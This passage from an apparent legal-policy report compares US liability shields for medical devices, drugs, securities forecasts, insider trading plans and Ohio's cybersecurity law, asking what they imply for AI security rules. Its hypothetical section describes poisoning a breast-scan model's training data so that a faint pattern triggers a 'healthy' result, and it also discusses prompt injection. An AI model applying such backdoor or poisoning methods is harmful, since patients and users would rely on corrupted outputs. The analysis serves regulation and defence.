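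Charles Riegel, however, lost his suit against Medtronic. In 1996 one of the company's balloon catheters burst in his coronary artery after his doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. This catheter had premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that approval, unlike clearance, is a safety review of a particular device. After approval, the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as approved and can't change anything that affects its safety without the FDA's permission. A jury that demanded a safer catheter would be adding a state requirement to the federal ones. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, also thought juries poorly placed to judge a design because they don't see the patients it helped, only the one it injured.

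Eight of the nine justices agreed with the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a summary for Congress, lists the claims that approval blocks, including negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal rule, for instance by building the device differently from the approved specification. Lawyers call this a parallel claim because the state-law duty adds nothing to the federal requirements.

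Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, described a milder approach used in most states, where a jury could treat compliance with federal rules as evidence that the manufacturer had taken care but still find it liable. She also noted that the ruling didn't settle what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval. The same question will often arise with new attacks on AI models.

### Drugs and the power to change a label

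Congress wrote no similar clause for prescription drugs. A drug company has to argue instead that it couldn't obey state and federal law at the same time. In three cases the result depended on what the company could change without the FDA's permission.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let Diana Levine keep the damages she had won from Wyeth, even though the FDA had approved the label on its anti-nausea drug, Phenergan. Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected the drug in a way that let it enter an artery. Wyeth could have given the warning that state law required, because a brand-name manufacturer may strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. The Court would have decided otherwise if Wyeth had shown by clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

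Generic manufacturers don't have this freedom because their labels must match the brand-name label, as the law firm Duane Morris (2014) explains. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug. The Court barred their claims over the warning because the manufacturers couldn't have changed it on their own. If their pharmacies had given them the brand-name version, the women could have sued.

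The Supreme Court blocked another kind of claim in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett suffered severe skin damage from sulindac, a generic painkiller, and won $21 million by arguing that the drug itself was unreasonably dangerous. The Court overturned the award because federal law barred Mutual from changing the active ingredient or the label. It rejected the argument that Mutual could have obeyed both federal and state law by taking the drug off the market.

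| Ruling | Product | What the FDA reviewed | Could the manufacturer change it alone? | Could the patient sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996) | Cleared pacemaker lead | Equivalence to an older device | Within limits | Yes |
| *Riegel* (2008) | Approved catheter | Safety and effectiveness | No, if the change affected safety | Only over a breach of federal rules |
| *Wyeth* (2009) | Brand-name drug | Safety and effectiveness | Yes, by strengthening the warning | Yes |
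| *Mensing* (2011) | Generic drug | Equivalence to the brand-name drug | No | Not over the warning |
| *Bartlett* (2013) | Generic drug | Equivalence to the brand-name drug | No | Not over the design |

Protection from lawsuits depends on how closely the FDA examined the particular product for devices, and on whether the manufacturer could have acted alone for drugs. These two tests can lead to opposite results. Ginsburg considered the review of brand-name drugs at least as rigorous as that of approved devices, yet brand-name manufacturers remain liable. Generic manufacturers have more protection, even though their drugs get a lighter review.

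The drug rulings make sense if the aim is to avoid punishing a company for obeying the law. But a company that can neither act on a newly discovered risk nor be sued over it has little reason to look for one.

### Warnings that come late

Serious drug risks often emerge long after approval. An FDA review of safety-related label changes from 2010 found that the most critical kinds, boxed warnings and contraindications, came a median of 10 and 13 years after approval, respectively. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a study in which a standard reference book for doctors documented only half of newly discovered serious reactions within seven years.

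By then, generics have often replaced the original product. In testimony on the FDA's rules, Public Citizen cited a 2012 industry figure that 45% of generics sold, about 2,000 products, no longer had a brand-name version on the market. It argued that if generic manufacturers don't monitor those drugs and propose new warnings, no manufacturer will.

The FDA tried to change this in November 2013. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, it proposed letting generic manufacturers temporarily update their labels when they learned of a new risk. This would have exposed them to lawsuits over warnings again, which the FDA considered an advantage because liability gives companies a reason to monitor their drugs. The generic industry objected strongly, and the FDA withdrew the proposal in 2018.

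The figures on late warnings show why monitoring matters, but not whether generic manufacturers did less of it after *Mensing*. In *Bartlett*, Mutual already knew of the rare reaction, according to RAPS, but couldn't add it to the label. More monitoring wouldn't have helped Bartlett unless someone had acted on the results. To measure the effect on monitoring, a researcher could count the safety reports and label-change requests that generic manufacturers sent to the FDA before and after June 2011. Brand-name manufacturers would be the comparison, since the ruling didn't change their liability.

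### What firms and doctors did when liability changed

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on devices. It uses *Riegel* as a natural experiment, comparing the change in FDA approvals for high-risk product categories with the change for low-risk ones. Approvals rose more in the high-risk categories, where protection from lawsuits was most valuable. Doctors' treatment patterns also changed in a way consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors.

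These results are good evidence that manufacturers respond to a shield, but they don't show whether manufacturers became less careful. If high-risk approvals rose by ten more than low-risk ones, manufacturers might have rushed out ten devices that they would otherwise have tested further, or they might just as easily have launched ten useful devices that they had held back for fear of lawsuits. The approval count would be the same either way, and the FDA reviewed every device.

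There is evidence that fear of lawsuits holds back useful products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* compares medical implants with other technologies before and after a sudden increase in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers showed no significant change. Presumably implants were a small market for the suppliers, who could avoid the risk by selling their materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most liability lawsuits over implants.

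A supplier of general-purpose AI models could react in the same way. If it faced large claims whenever a poisoned model harmed a patient, it might stop selling to medical device makers rather than check its training data more carefully. Patients would then lose some useful products, and the remaining ones might be no safer.

Liability can also have surprising effects when several parties share it. In *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020) studied punitive damages, which courts award to punish misconduct rather than to compensate the victim. A greater risk of punitive damages was associated with lower use of prescription drugs in states that cap damages for non-economic harm, such as pain, and with higher use in states without those caps.

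Helland and colleagues attribute the increase to drug companies operating nationally and doctors locally. Suppose a drug company could run a safety study for $10 million, and the study would save it $1 million in damages in each state where patients can sue it. If only one state moves liability from doctors to drug companies, the company won't run the study. Doctors in that state, who now face less liability, prescribe the drug more freely, so patients take more of a drug that is no safer. A cap probably weakens this effect because doctors in states with a cap already face less liability.

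Federal preemption changes liability in all 50 states at once. If patients everywhere could sue the company in this example, the study would save it $50 million and be well worth running. Preemption would remove that whole saving. Results from single states therefore don't apply directly to a ruling like *Riegel*, which might affect a national manufacturer far more.

The studies differ mostly because they measure approvals, inventions or prescriptions, and none measures testing. The effect of a shield should also depend on how well someone else checks the product. If the FDA reviews a hazard thoroughly, lawsuits may add more cost than safety, and supporters of preemption argue that fear of 50 different state laws leads companies to give too many warnings. If the FDA hasn't considered the hazard, liability may be the main reason companies consider it.

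In *Medical Device Dangers*, Horvath emphasises that patients, doctors and insurers depend on manufacturers for information about a device's risks, and that this information is expensive to produce. Lawsuits can make the expense worthwhile, but he argues that courts are increasingly blocking them. He estimates that medical devices caused up to 83,000 deaths and 1.7 million injuries in a recent decade, though these totals don't measure how much of the harm more lawsuits would have prevented.

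### Few AI devices have the shield

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries up to June 2026, about three-quarters of which were in radiology.

| Route to market | Authorisations | Share | Protection from state lawsuits |
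|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% | Generally none, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | Not settled by the Supreme Court |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% | Strong, under *Riegel* |

De Novo is a route for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predecessor to compare them with. The FDA does consider a De Novo device's safety, so its manufacturer has a better argument for preemption than the maker of a cleared device. Even if courts accepted that argument every time, preemption would cover only 61 authorisations, or 3.8%. The number of separate devices is smaller, because four of the 21 approvals were supplements, which cover changes to already approved devices.

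The share of AI devices that go through approval is unlikely to rise quickly. Once the FDA has accepted a new kind of device through De Novo, later versions can use clearance. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants had led to 181 clearances. Clearance is also faster. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of 952 AI devices, found a median review time of 134 days for clearance and 349 for approval. A company is unlikely to choose the longer review just for protection from lawsuits, and the device's risk class usually decides the route anyway.

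Most AI device makers therefore still have the ordinary incentive to prevent harm, since patients can sue them. But the FDA's review may do little to help them find weaknesses in the model. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced many cleared AI devices to predecessors without AI. Comparing a neural network with a conventional program can show that both find the same abnormalities in a scan, but it won't reveal a backdoor that only the neural network could have.

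### Security rules for AI devices

Congress added cybersecurity duties to device law in 2022, in section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the main ones. Companies must have processes that give "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" and must submit a plan to monitor and fix vulnerabilities within a reasonable time after the device goes on sale. They must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components, but that requirement does not mention training data.

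Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Many AI devices fit this definition. A scanner that cannot connect to the internet falls outside it, even though an attacker could have poisoned the scanner's model during training.

The duty to make a device "cybersecure" is broad enough to cover attacks on the model, much like the general duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The details are in non-binding guidance. The FDA's final general guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), replaces a June 2025 version and recommends what manufacturers should document. It recommends controls to assess, such as secure design, but requires no specific technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*.

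The FDA guidance that covers AI-specific attacks is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation" on its cover page. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to AI devices and recommends what manufacturers should submit about their models.

Progress has been slow. According to Chen (2026), a consultant on device regulation, the guidance was on the FDA's list of top priorities for fiscal 2024 and again for 2025 before the draft appeared. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version had returned to the top list for fiscal 2027, which runs through September 2027.

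A manufacturer can therefore follow all the final security guidance without using the FDA's own list of attacks on AI. A careful reviewer may still ask about poisoned data, since section 524B is broad enough to justify the question, but outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers do so consistently.

In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had yet authorised a generative AI device, although in March the agency had given an app for patients a "breakthrough" designation. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor such devices. The paper proposes a matrix for rating their risk, but the law firm Covington (2026) points out that it is unclear how the matrix relates to the existing device classes. The answer will affect lawsuits, because the makers of products that could be open to prompt injection, such as medical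 chatbots, would get *Riegel*'s protection if those products needed premarket approval, but generally not if clearance were enough.

*Lohr* probably still applies to the cybersecurity of cleared devices, despite Section 524B. A manufacturer could argue that the decision is out of date because the FDA now looks at the security of a particular device before clearing it. But Section 524B imposes the same general duty on every cyber device, and in *Lohr* the Court refused to let general federal rules on manufacturing and labelling displace state claims. In this respect American law is stricter with firms than the signature reading of the EU AI Act's deeming rule.

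### A poisoned model in an approved device

No court seems to have ruled on a poisoned model in an approved device, so the analysis of the hypothetical case below relies on existing rulings. Its conclusions are not settled law.

Suppose a company has premarket approval for software that detects tumours in breast scans. Before the approval, an attacker added mislabelled scans to a public dataset that the company used for training. The model therefore classifies any scan with a certain faint pattern as healthy. A patient's scan contains the pattern, the software misses her tumour, and she sues the company for failing to check its data.

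Her claim would probably be barred. The company sold the model that the FDA had approved, and a jury that demanded different training or more testing would be adding to the federal requirements. She could reasonably reply that the FDA never considered poisoning and so set no requirement on it, and the question Ginsburg left open about defects discovered later gives this argument some support. But the majority in *Riegel* treated approval as covering the device in its approved form, without asking whether the FDA had studied the particular weakness that injured Riegel.

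A parallel claim based on section 524B has a better chance. If the company had no process for checking outside data, she could argue that it lacked the required assurance of cybersecurity and that state law demands no more. The company would answer that the duty is too general for a jury to identify a breach. Lower courts have disagreed about how specific a federal rule must be to support a parallel claim. Even in final form, the AI guidance wouldn't create a more specific duty, because its recommendations aren't binding. She also couldn't sue merely because the company misled the FDA about its data, since the Supreme Court barred such claims in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001).

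Her case would be much stronger if the model had been poisoned after the approval. If someone at a supplier replaced the model file, the company sold a product that differed from the approved specification, which is a typical basis for a parallel claim. An expert could prove the difference by comparing the hashes of the approved file and the replacement.

Retraining after approval is harder to judge. The FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. If the company retrained its model on poisoned scans and skipped a test in the plan, it broke a federal requirement, so she could sue.

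If the company ran every test in the plan and none of them caught the backdoor, it would argue that the approval protects it from the lawsuit. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the plan exempts the company from filing a new application only if the device remains safe and effective. The plaintiff could argue that a model with a backdoor is neither, so the company needed permission it never requested. A court might find this too harsh on a company that had followed its plan exactly. Such plans also weaken one reason for the shield in *Riegel*, which was that a manufacturer can't change an approved device on its own.

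The company might also discover the backdoor after the sale and leave it in place. Section 524B requires a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, and a company that ignored its own plan would be open to a parallel claim. It would struggle to argue that the FDA had prevented a fix, because the agency generally lets manufacturers make changes that only improve security without prior review. Replacing a model could alter its diagnoses and so might need permission, but the company could warn hospitals while it waited.

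If the software had only a clearance, as nearly all AI devices do, the patient could sue over the design from the start. She would still have to prove that a pattern invisible to her doctors caused the error. That may be harder than winning any of the arguments about preemption, especially if only the company can inspect the model.

For approved devices, the law can expose a company to more lawsuits if it promises more diligence. A company that describes thorough checks for poisoned data in its application may have to carry them out, and patients can sue if it doesn't, but it takes on no such specific duty if it never mentions poisoning. The FDA could correct this without new legislation, because it can attach conditions to an approval. It could require manufacturers of AI devices to record where their training data came from and to test each new version of the model for backdoors. Patients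 could then sue a company that skipped the test, because it would have broken a federal requirement.

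## United States securities law: safe harbours for forecasts and trading plans

American securities law has two safe harbours whose effects researchers can measure fairly well. One protects companies that publish forecasts, and the other protects executives who sell their own company's shares under a prearranged plan. Forecasts are public, and executives report their share sales to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Researchers can therefore compare how companies and executives behaved before and after a rule changed, which is rarely possible with product testing.

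### Two ways to protect a forecast

If a company forecasts a good year and then has a bad one, its share price falls and shareholders may sue for fraud. Congress thought fear of such lawsuits was "muzzling" managers, and in 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act's safe harbour, now in the U.S. Code, covers forward-looking statements, such as projections of revenue, plans for new products and the assumptions behind them.

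A company is protected from investors' claims over a forecast if either of two main conditions is met. The first is that the company labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results different. The second is that the investors can't prove that the executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. Recklessness is enough for liability over a statement about the present, but not over a forecast.

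The safe harbour for forecasts applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act. It doesn't cover formal financial statements or a company's first sale of shares to the public, and a company loses it for three years after certain convictions or fraud orders. But it creates no duty to update an outdated forecast.

Judge Katzmann (2010) dealt with both conditions in *Slayton v. American Express Co*. American Express had lost $182 million on risky bonds in the first quarter of 2001. According to the newspaper article the investors relied on, executives learned in early May that more losses were coming. The company's chief executive asked how large the losses would be, and a colleague replied that they didn't know enough "to even give you a range". On 15 May the company nevertheless reported that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be substantially lower than in the first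 quarter. In July it announced a further loss of $826 million.

The company pointed to its warning that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses. The court found this too vague and close to boilerplate. It amounted to a warning that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. The company had also used the same words since January, although its executives had learned much since then.

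American Express still won, because the investors hadn't shown actual knowledge. The court called the question close, but thought it more plausible that the executives had honestly expected smaller losses. The chief executive was reportedly "stunned" by the July estimate.

Five years later, Judge Rogers (2015), in *In re Harman International Industries*, ruled for the investors at the same early stage of a lawsuit. Harman made audio and navigation equipment. In April 2007 its chief executive told analysts that a plan to sell 618,000 portable navigation devices that year was "proceeding". The investors alleged that much of the stock was already obsolete, and the company missed the target by more than 200,000 devices. Harman's annual report had warned only that sales could suffer if it failed to develop new products that customers accepted.

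The court held that a warning that something might happen isn't meaningful if it has already happened. A company must tailor its warnings to its own business and to the particular forecast, and revise them when circumstances change. Harman's annual reports for 2006 and 2007 had almost identical warnings. But a company doesn't have to predict the exact cause of a bad result if it has warned of risks of similar significance.

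A company must know what could go wrong to write a tailored warning, but the actual-knowledge condition can reward it for not finding out. Similarly, a supplier that has never checked its data can honestly certify that the data contains nothing "known" to be compromised. The incentive not to investigate has limits. The SEC argued in *Slayton*, and both sides accepted, that a forecast implies a reasonable basis, so an executive who knows he has none isn't protected. The trial court also counted the company's prompt investigation in its favour.

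For a rule on AI security, the tailored warning is a much better model than a condition based on actual knowledge, which would protect a manufacturer that never tested its product. Under a tailored-warning rule, a manufacturer of software that ranks job applications would have to describe how hidden instructions could affect its product, and revise the description after finding that they had.

### More forecasts and longer warnings

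*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examines 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act, significantly more of them forecast earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts also rose. Those were boom years for technology companies, so the Act may not explain all of the increase.

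Two and a half years after the Act, Rosen gave a much less favourable assessment in a law journal, arguing that the safe harbour mostly codified protections that judges had already developed and that it had "wholly failed" to produce more forward-looking disclosure. The counts by Johnson and colleagues are better evidence on whether disclosure increased, at least for the industries they studied.

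The protection also seems to work in court. Earlier research had found that a more positive tone in companies' statements goes with a higher risk of shareholder lawsuits. *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (Cazier, Merkley and Treu, 2020) found that this link was significantly weaker for forward-looking statements than for other statements, as one would expect if the safe harbour shields them. Managers can therefore be optimistic about the future at less legal risk than about the present, but the study didn't measure whether their optimism about the future is less justified.

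The evidence on warnings is more directly relevant to diligence. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, a 2007 study of warnings under the safe harbour, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits wrote more cautionary language, changed it more from year to year and made it easier to read. They added warnings when their risk rose but didn't remove any when it fell.

The loosely worded condition led to better risk disclosure mainly at companies that expected someone to challenge it. In 2005 the SEC made lists of risk factors mandatory. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that disclosure quality had differed markedly between companies at high and low risk of lawsuits while disclosure was voluntary, and that the gap narrowed under the mandate. An AI company that thinks nobody will trace a manipulated ranking to its model is much like a company at low risk of lawsuits,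 so a voluntary safe harbour may do little to make it test for manipulation.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes a study that compared companies that had already listed their risks voluntarily with those that began only when the SEC required it. The latter group then issued more forward-looking statements, apparently because their managers saw less risk of a lawsuit. The warnings they now had to write also helped to protect their forecasts. A manufacturer could similarly reuse a file prepared for general security rules to claim protection over its model. Whether this reuse is sensible or a loophole depends on whether the file deals with the model.

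Companies continue to write boilerplate even though courts reject it. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports the chairman's complaint that risk factors have become one of the longest parts of annual reports and are "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Legal teams list generic hazards such as natural disasters to claim the safe harbours. Lawyers have reason to do this, because adding a warning costs almost nothing, while omitting the wrong one could be expensive. Suing over a warning is also hard. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a 2024 ruling that successful challenges at the early stage are "relatively uncommon".

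Atkins has suggested another safe harbour as a remedy. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, the US Chamber of Commerce wants one for events that would affect most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, replied that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how exposed a particular company is and what plans it has.

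The investor's argument applies well to prompt injection, which is common to many AI products but far more dangerous in some than in others. If a rule excused companies from discussing common attacks, buyers would lose information they need.

These studies counted forecasts, warnings and lawsuits, but none measured whether companies investigated their risks more thoroughly. The safe harbour's first condition requires only a list of risks, which a company can make longer and more readable without running any new tests.

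### Selling shares under a plan

Company executives often receive much of their pay in shares and want to sell some of them. They also regularly know things that investors don't, such as disappointing sales figures, and the law forbids them to trade while they know anything important of this kind. Shareholders' lawyers look for suspicious sales. Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, found that net sales by insiders correlated with allegations of insider trading in shareholder lawsuits after the 1995 Act, but not before it.

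In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives a defence against insider trading claims if they plan their sales in advance. An executive had to adopt a written plan in good faith while she had no inside information. The plan set the number or value of shares and the dates or price limits, and a third party such as a broker carried it out. If she later learned inside information, the sales could still go ahead because she had already decided on them.

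The original rule set few limits on trading plans. It required no minimum wait between adopting a plan and selling, and a plan could consist of a single sale. An executive could have several plans at once. She could change a plan only when she had no inside information, but she could cancel it at any time, even because of inside information. The SEC didn't require anyone to publish the plans.

*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) explains how cancelling a trading plan could be profitable. Suppose a drug company executive has a plan to sell 10,000 shares at $50 before the results of a trial come out. The trial is equally likely to succeed, which would raise the price to $70, or fail, which would lower it to $30. If she learns early that the drug has failed, she lets the plan run and receives $500,000. If she learns early that it works, she cancels the plan and sells after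 the announcement for $700,000. On average she receives $600,000, compared with $500,000 if she had to keep to the plan. Neither adopting the plan nor selling the shares breaks the rule.

### Gains after a short wait

*SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) was the first prominent study of the rule's effects. Jagolinzer found that sales under plans tended to follow good company performance and come before bad performance. Executives with plans also timed their trades better than colleagues without plans at the same companies. The study relied on companies that chose to disclose plans, and these may not have been typical.

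Sen disputed the finding using a more comprehensive set of sales, reported between January 2003 and June 2006. He identified plan sales from footnotes in the executives' filings and found that the abnormal returns afterwards (the difference between actual returns and those predicted from the market) were indistinguishable from zero. He argued that the usual way of averaging gave too much weight to sales that came before a fall in the share price.

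Larcker and colleagues knew when executives had adopted their plans, so they could look more closely. Their data covered 20,595 plans by 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies from January 2016 to May 2020, with sales worth $105.3 billion. They measured how each company's shares performed against its industry in the six months after the first sale under a plan.

| Wait between adopting the plan and the first sale | Share of plans | Later return compared with the industry |
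|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 14% | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days | 25% | −1.5% |
| Over 60 days | 61% | No sign of avoided losses |

If the plans in the last row averaged zero, the average for all plans would be only about −0.7%. An effect that small is easy to miss in noisy share prices, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. The problem was concentrated in a minority of plans, and researchers could see it clearly only after they separated plans by the length of the wait.

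About half the plans consisted of a single sale, which is hard to reconcile with the SEC's original idea of a "regular, pre-established program". Single sales avoided losses however long the executive waited to sell after adopting the plan, and when the wait was short, the shares then fell 4% relative to their industry. Another warning sign was a first sale before the company announced its results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. This happened in 38% of plans, and the shares then lagged their industry by 2% to 3%. In 1% of plans, the first sale took place on the day the executive adopted the plan.

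Larcker and colleagues caution that these patterns can't prove that any particular executive used inside information. But the averages are hard to explain if executives with short waits knew no more than other investors.

Other researchers think the plans did some good even under the original rule. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) studied 13,930 sales by 1,629 chief executives between 2013 and 2020 and found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them. This is compatible with the results from *Gaming the System*, because a plan may restrain most executives while giving a legal defence to the few who abuse it.

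### What the SEC changed in 2022

The SEC adopted a waiting period more than 13 years after Jagolinzer's study, though it moved fairly quickly once its chairman called for one in September 2020. Later that year, well-timed sales by executives of Covid vaccine companies drew attention to the rule. Larcker and colleagues published their figures in January 2021 and recommended a wait of four to six months. The SEC proposed 120 days in December 2021 and adopted 90 days a year later.

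*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) lists the main changes. After adopting a plan, executives must wait at least 90 days before trading under it, and until two business days after the company files its report for the quarter in which they adopted it. They must certify that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith, and must continue to act in good faith while the plan lasts. Companies must disclose when executives adopt, change or end plans. Other employees must wait 30 days, according to NASPP, an association for people who administer employee share plans. Insiders generally can't have overlapping plans, and may adopt only one single-sale plan in any 12-month period.

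Law firms and trade associations had objected that 90 days was too long and that executives would stop using plans. Kim and colleagues compared sales before and after the amendment.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plan sales within 90 days of adopting the plan | 31.1% | 1.7% |
| Share of all insider sales made under plans | 52.5% | 50.3% |

Use of plans therefore fell only slightly, despite predictions of an exodus. Kim and colleagues think the true decline was probably larger, because some executives didn't report that their earlier sales were under plans. Sales under plans were followed by smaller losses than before, and executives became less likely to sell just before disappointing earnings.

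A smaller price fall after a sale could mean only that investors had stopped treating plan sales as bad news, so Kim and colleagues also measured how much the sales moved the price on the day of the sale, before investors knew that an insider was selling. That effect shrank too, which suggests that the sales reflected less inside information.

Executives who had previously sold soon after adopting plans reduced their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than other executives did. The number of sales they made outside plans stayed fairly stable, so most of the abuse seems to have stopped rather than shifted there, but those sales still looked opportunistic. The improvement was concentrated at companies where sales after short waits had been common, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of weak internal policies.

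The amendment was less successful with cancellations. Executives can still end a plan when they expect good news, and the company has to disclose the cancellation only in its next quarterly or annual report. Share prices tended to rise after executives ended their plans, as in the drug company example. Faster disclosure might help. The amendment also required prompt reports of gifts of shares. Executives had been able to backdate these gifts to a day when the price was high to claim a larger tax benefit. Prices used to fall after the reported date of a gift, but no longer do.

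The drawback was that share prices at the companies most affected by the new waiting period began to reflect information somewhat less well. Other investors learn something from insiders' sales, even when the insiders shouldn't be making them.

### A condition that someone can check

The original rule already denied the defence to anyone who had inside information when they adopted a plan, as the worst executives did. But an investigator would have had to prove what an executive knew that day, while the written plan was easy to produce. An executive who wanted to abuse the rule could therefore meet the requirement that people could check and hope that nobody could prove she had inside information.

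The waiting period avoids the need to determine what an executive knew when she adopted her trading plan. After 90 days and a published quarterly report, much of the inside information she might have had is public or out of date. Anyone who knows when she adopted the plan and when she first traded under it can tell whether she waited long enough. Executives have almost always complied, with only 1.7% of plan sales after the amendment coming within 90 days.

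Many trading plans went further than the safe harbour required. Under the original rule, 61% had a wait of more than 60 days, though the law required none. Financial advisers recommended various waits, and first sales clustered at 14 and 30 days, so custom mattered too. The exact wording of the rule mattered most for the minority looking for a way round it. A safe harbour for AI security should likewise be written to constrain manufacturers who would look for a way round it, since careful ones will probably test their models whatever it requires.

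The certification is the part of the amendment most like the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the SEC also added a waiting period, which works even if the executive lies. For an AI product, the nearest equivalent to the waiting period would be a dated report in which a tester the manufacturer didn't choose describes attacks on the version that went on sale.

The SEC was also able to tighten one condition without abolishing the defence, much as the European Commission can withdraw the presumption of conformity from one clause of a standard. Trading plans remained popular afterwards, which suggests that requiring a model test need not drive firms away from a safe harbour altogether. However, a 90-day wait is a small burden for an executive compared with what a thorough test might cost a small software company.

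### Why AI testing is harder to measure

Records of a share sale show the date, the price and the seller's name, and later market prices show whether the seller avoided a loss. A company that skips a security test, such as a recruitment company that never tries hidden instructions on its model, files no comparable record. Researchers would therefore have no equivalent of the 20,595 trading plans to help them tell careful companies from careless ones.

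Even the share data was hard to get. Executives had to report the dates of their plans on a form for sales of restricted shares, but they filed 99% of these forms on paper between 2016 and 2019. The SEC kept the paper forms, which contained evidence of misuse, in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days. Larcker and colleagues had to buy their data from a company that scanned the forms.

Authorities responsible for AI products could avoid this by asking manufacturers to file a short record with each declaration, giving the date of the last attack test, the model version, the method and the share of attacks that succeeded. The records alone wouldn't be enough, because a manufacturer with a weak test would report a low success rate, so an authority could also attack a random sample of the products itself. If hidden instructions worked on 30% of attempts against products whose makers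 had used a fixed list of attacks, and on 5% against those whose makers had used adaptive attacks, the authority would have good reason to accept only adaptive tests.

A safe harbour for AI security is also harder to keep useful than one for insider trading, because attackers adapt. A 90-day wait before executives can trade is as useful next year as this year, since inside information goes out of date at roughly the same speed. But a test for prompt injection becomes less useful as attackers find new methods. The SEC left its conditions for trading plans essentially unchanged for 22 years. A safe harbour that names a particular security standard or test, as some state cybersecurity laws do, would need revision far more often to remain of any use against attacks on models.

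## United States state laws that reward general security standards

Several American states protect a firm from some of the consequences of a data breach if it followed a general security standard. Ohio's 2018 act was the first to offer this as a defence, according to the law firm Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. These laws are the closest existing parallel to the EU's deeming rule because they too reward general security work that may not have covered a firm's AI models.

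### What Ohio's act requires

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* creates an *affirmative defence*, which lets a firm escape liability even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The firm must prove that it has, maintains and complies with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to an accepted framework.

The accepted frameworks include NIST's general cybersecurity framework, its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, the controls of the Center for Internet Security, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which includes ISO/IEC 27001. Firms subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health data, can rely on those rules instead. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with another framework. When a framework is revised, a firm has one year to comply with the new version.

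The act's explanation of "reasonably conforms" is circular, because a programme reasonably conforms if it reasonably conforms to the current version of a listed framework. The act requires no certificate or audit, so a court would have to judge the programme after the breach. Vorys warns that conformity may be difficult to prove, because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. ISO/IEC 27001 does have one, and a certificate is convenient evidence, but the firm must also have followed its own programme.

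The firm must also design the programme to keep personal information secure and confidential, prevent unauthorised access, and protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards" to the information's security or integrity. The programme's scale should suit the firm's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost and availability of security tools.

The defence works only against tort claims, such as negligence, that allege poor security controls led to a data breach. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* notes that claims for breach of contract or violation of a statute are still possible.

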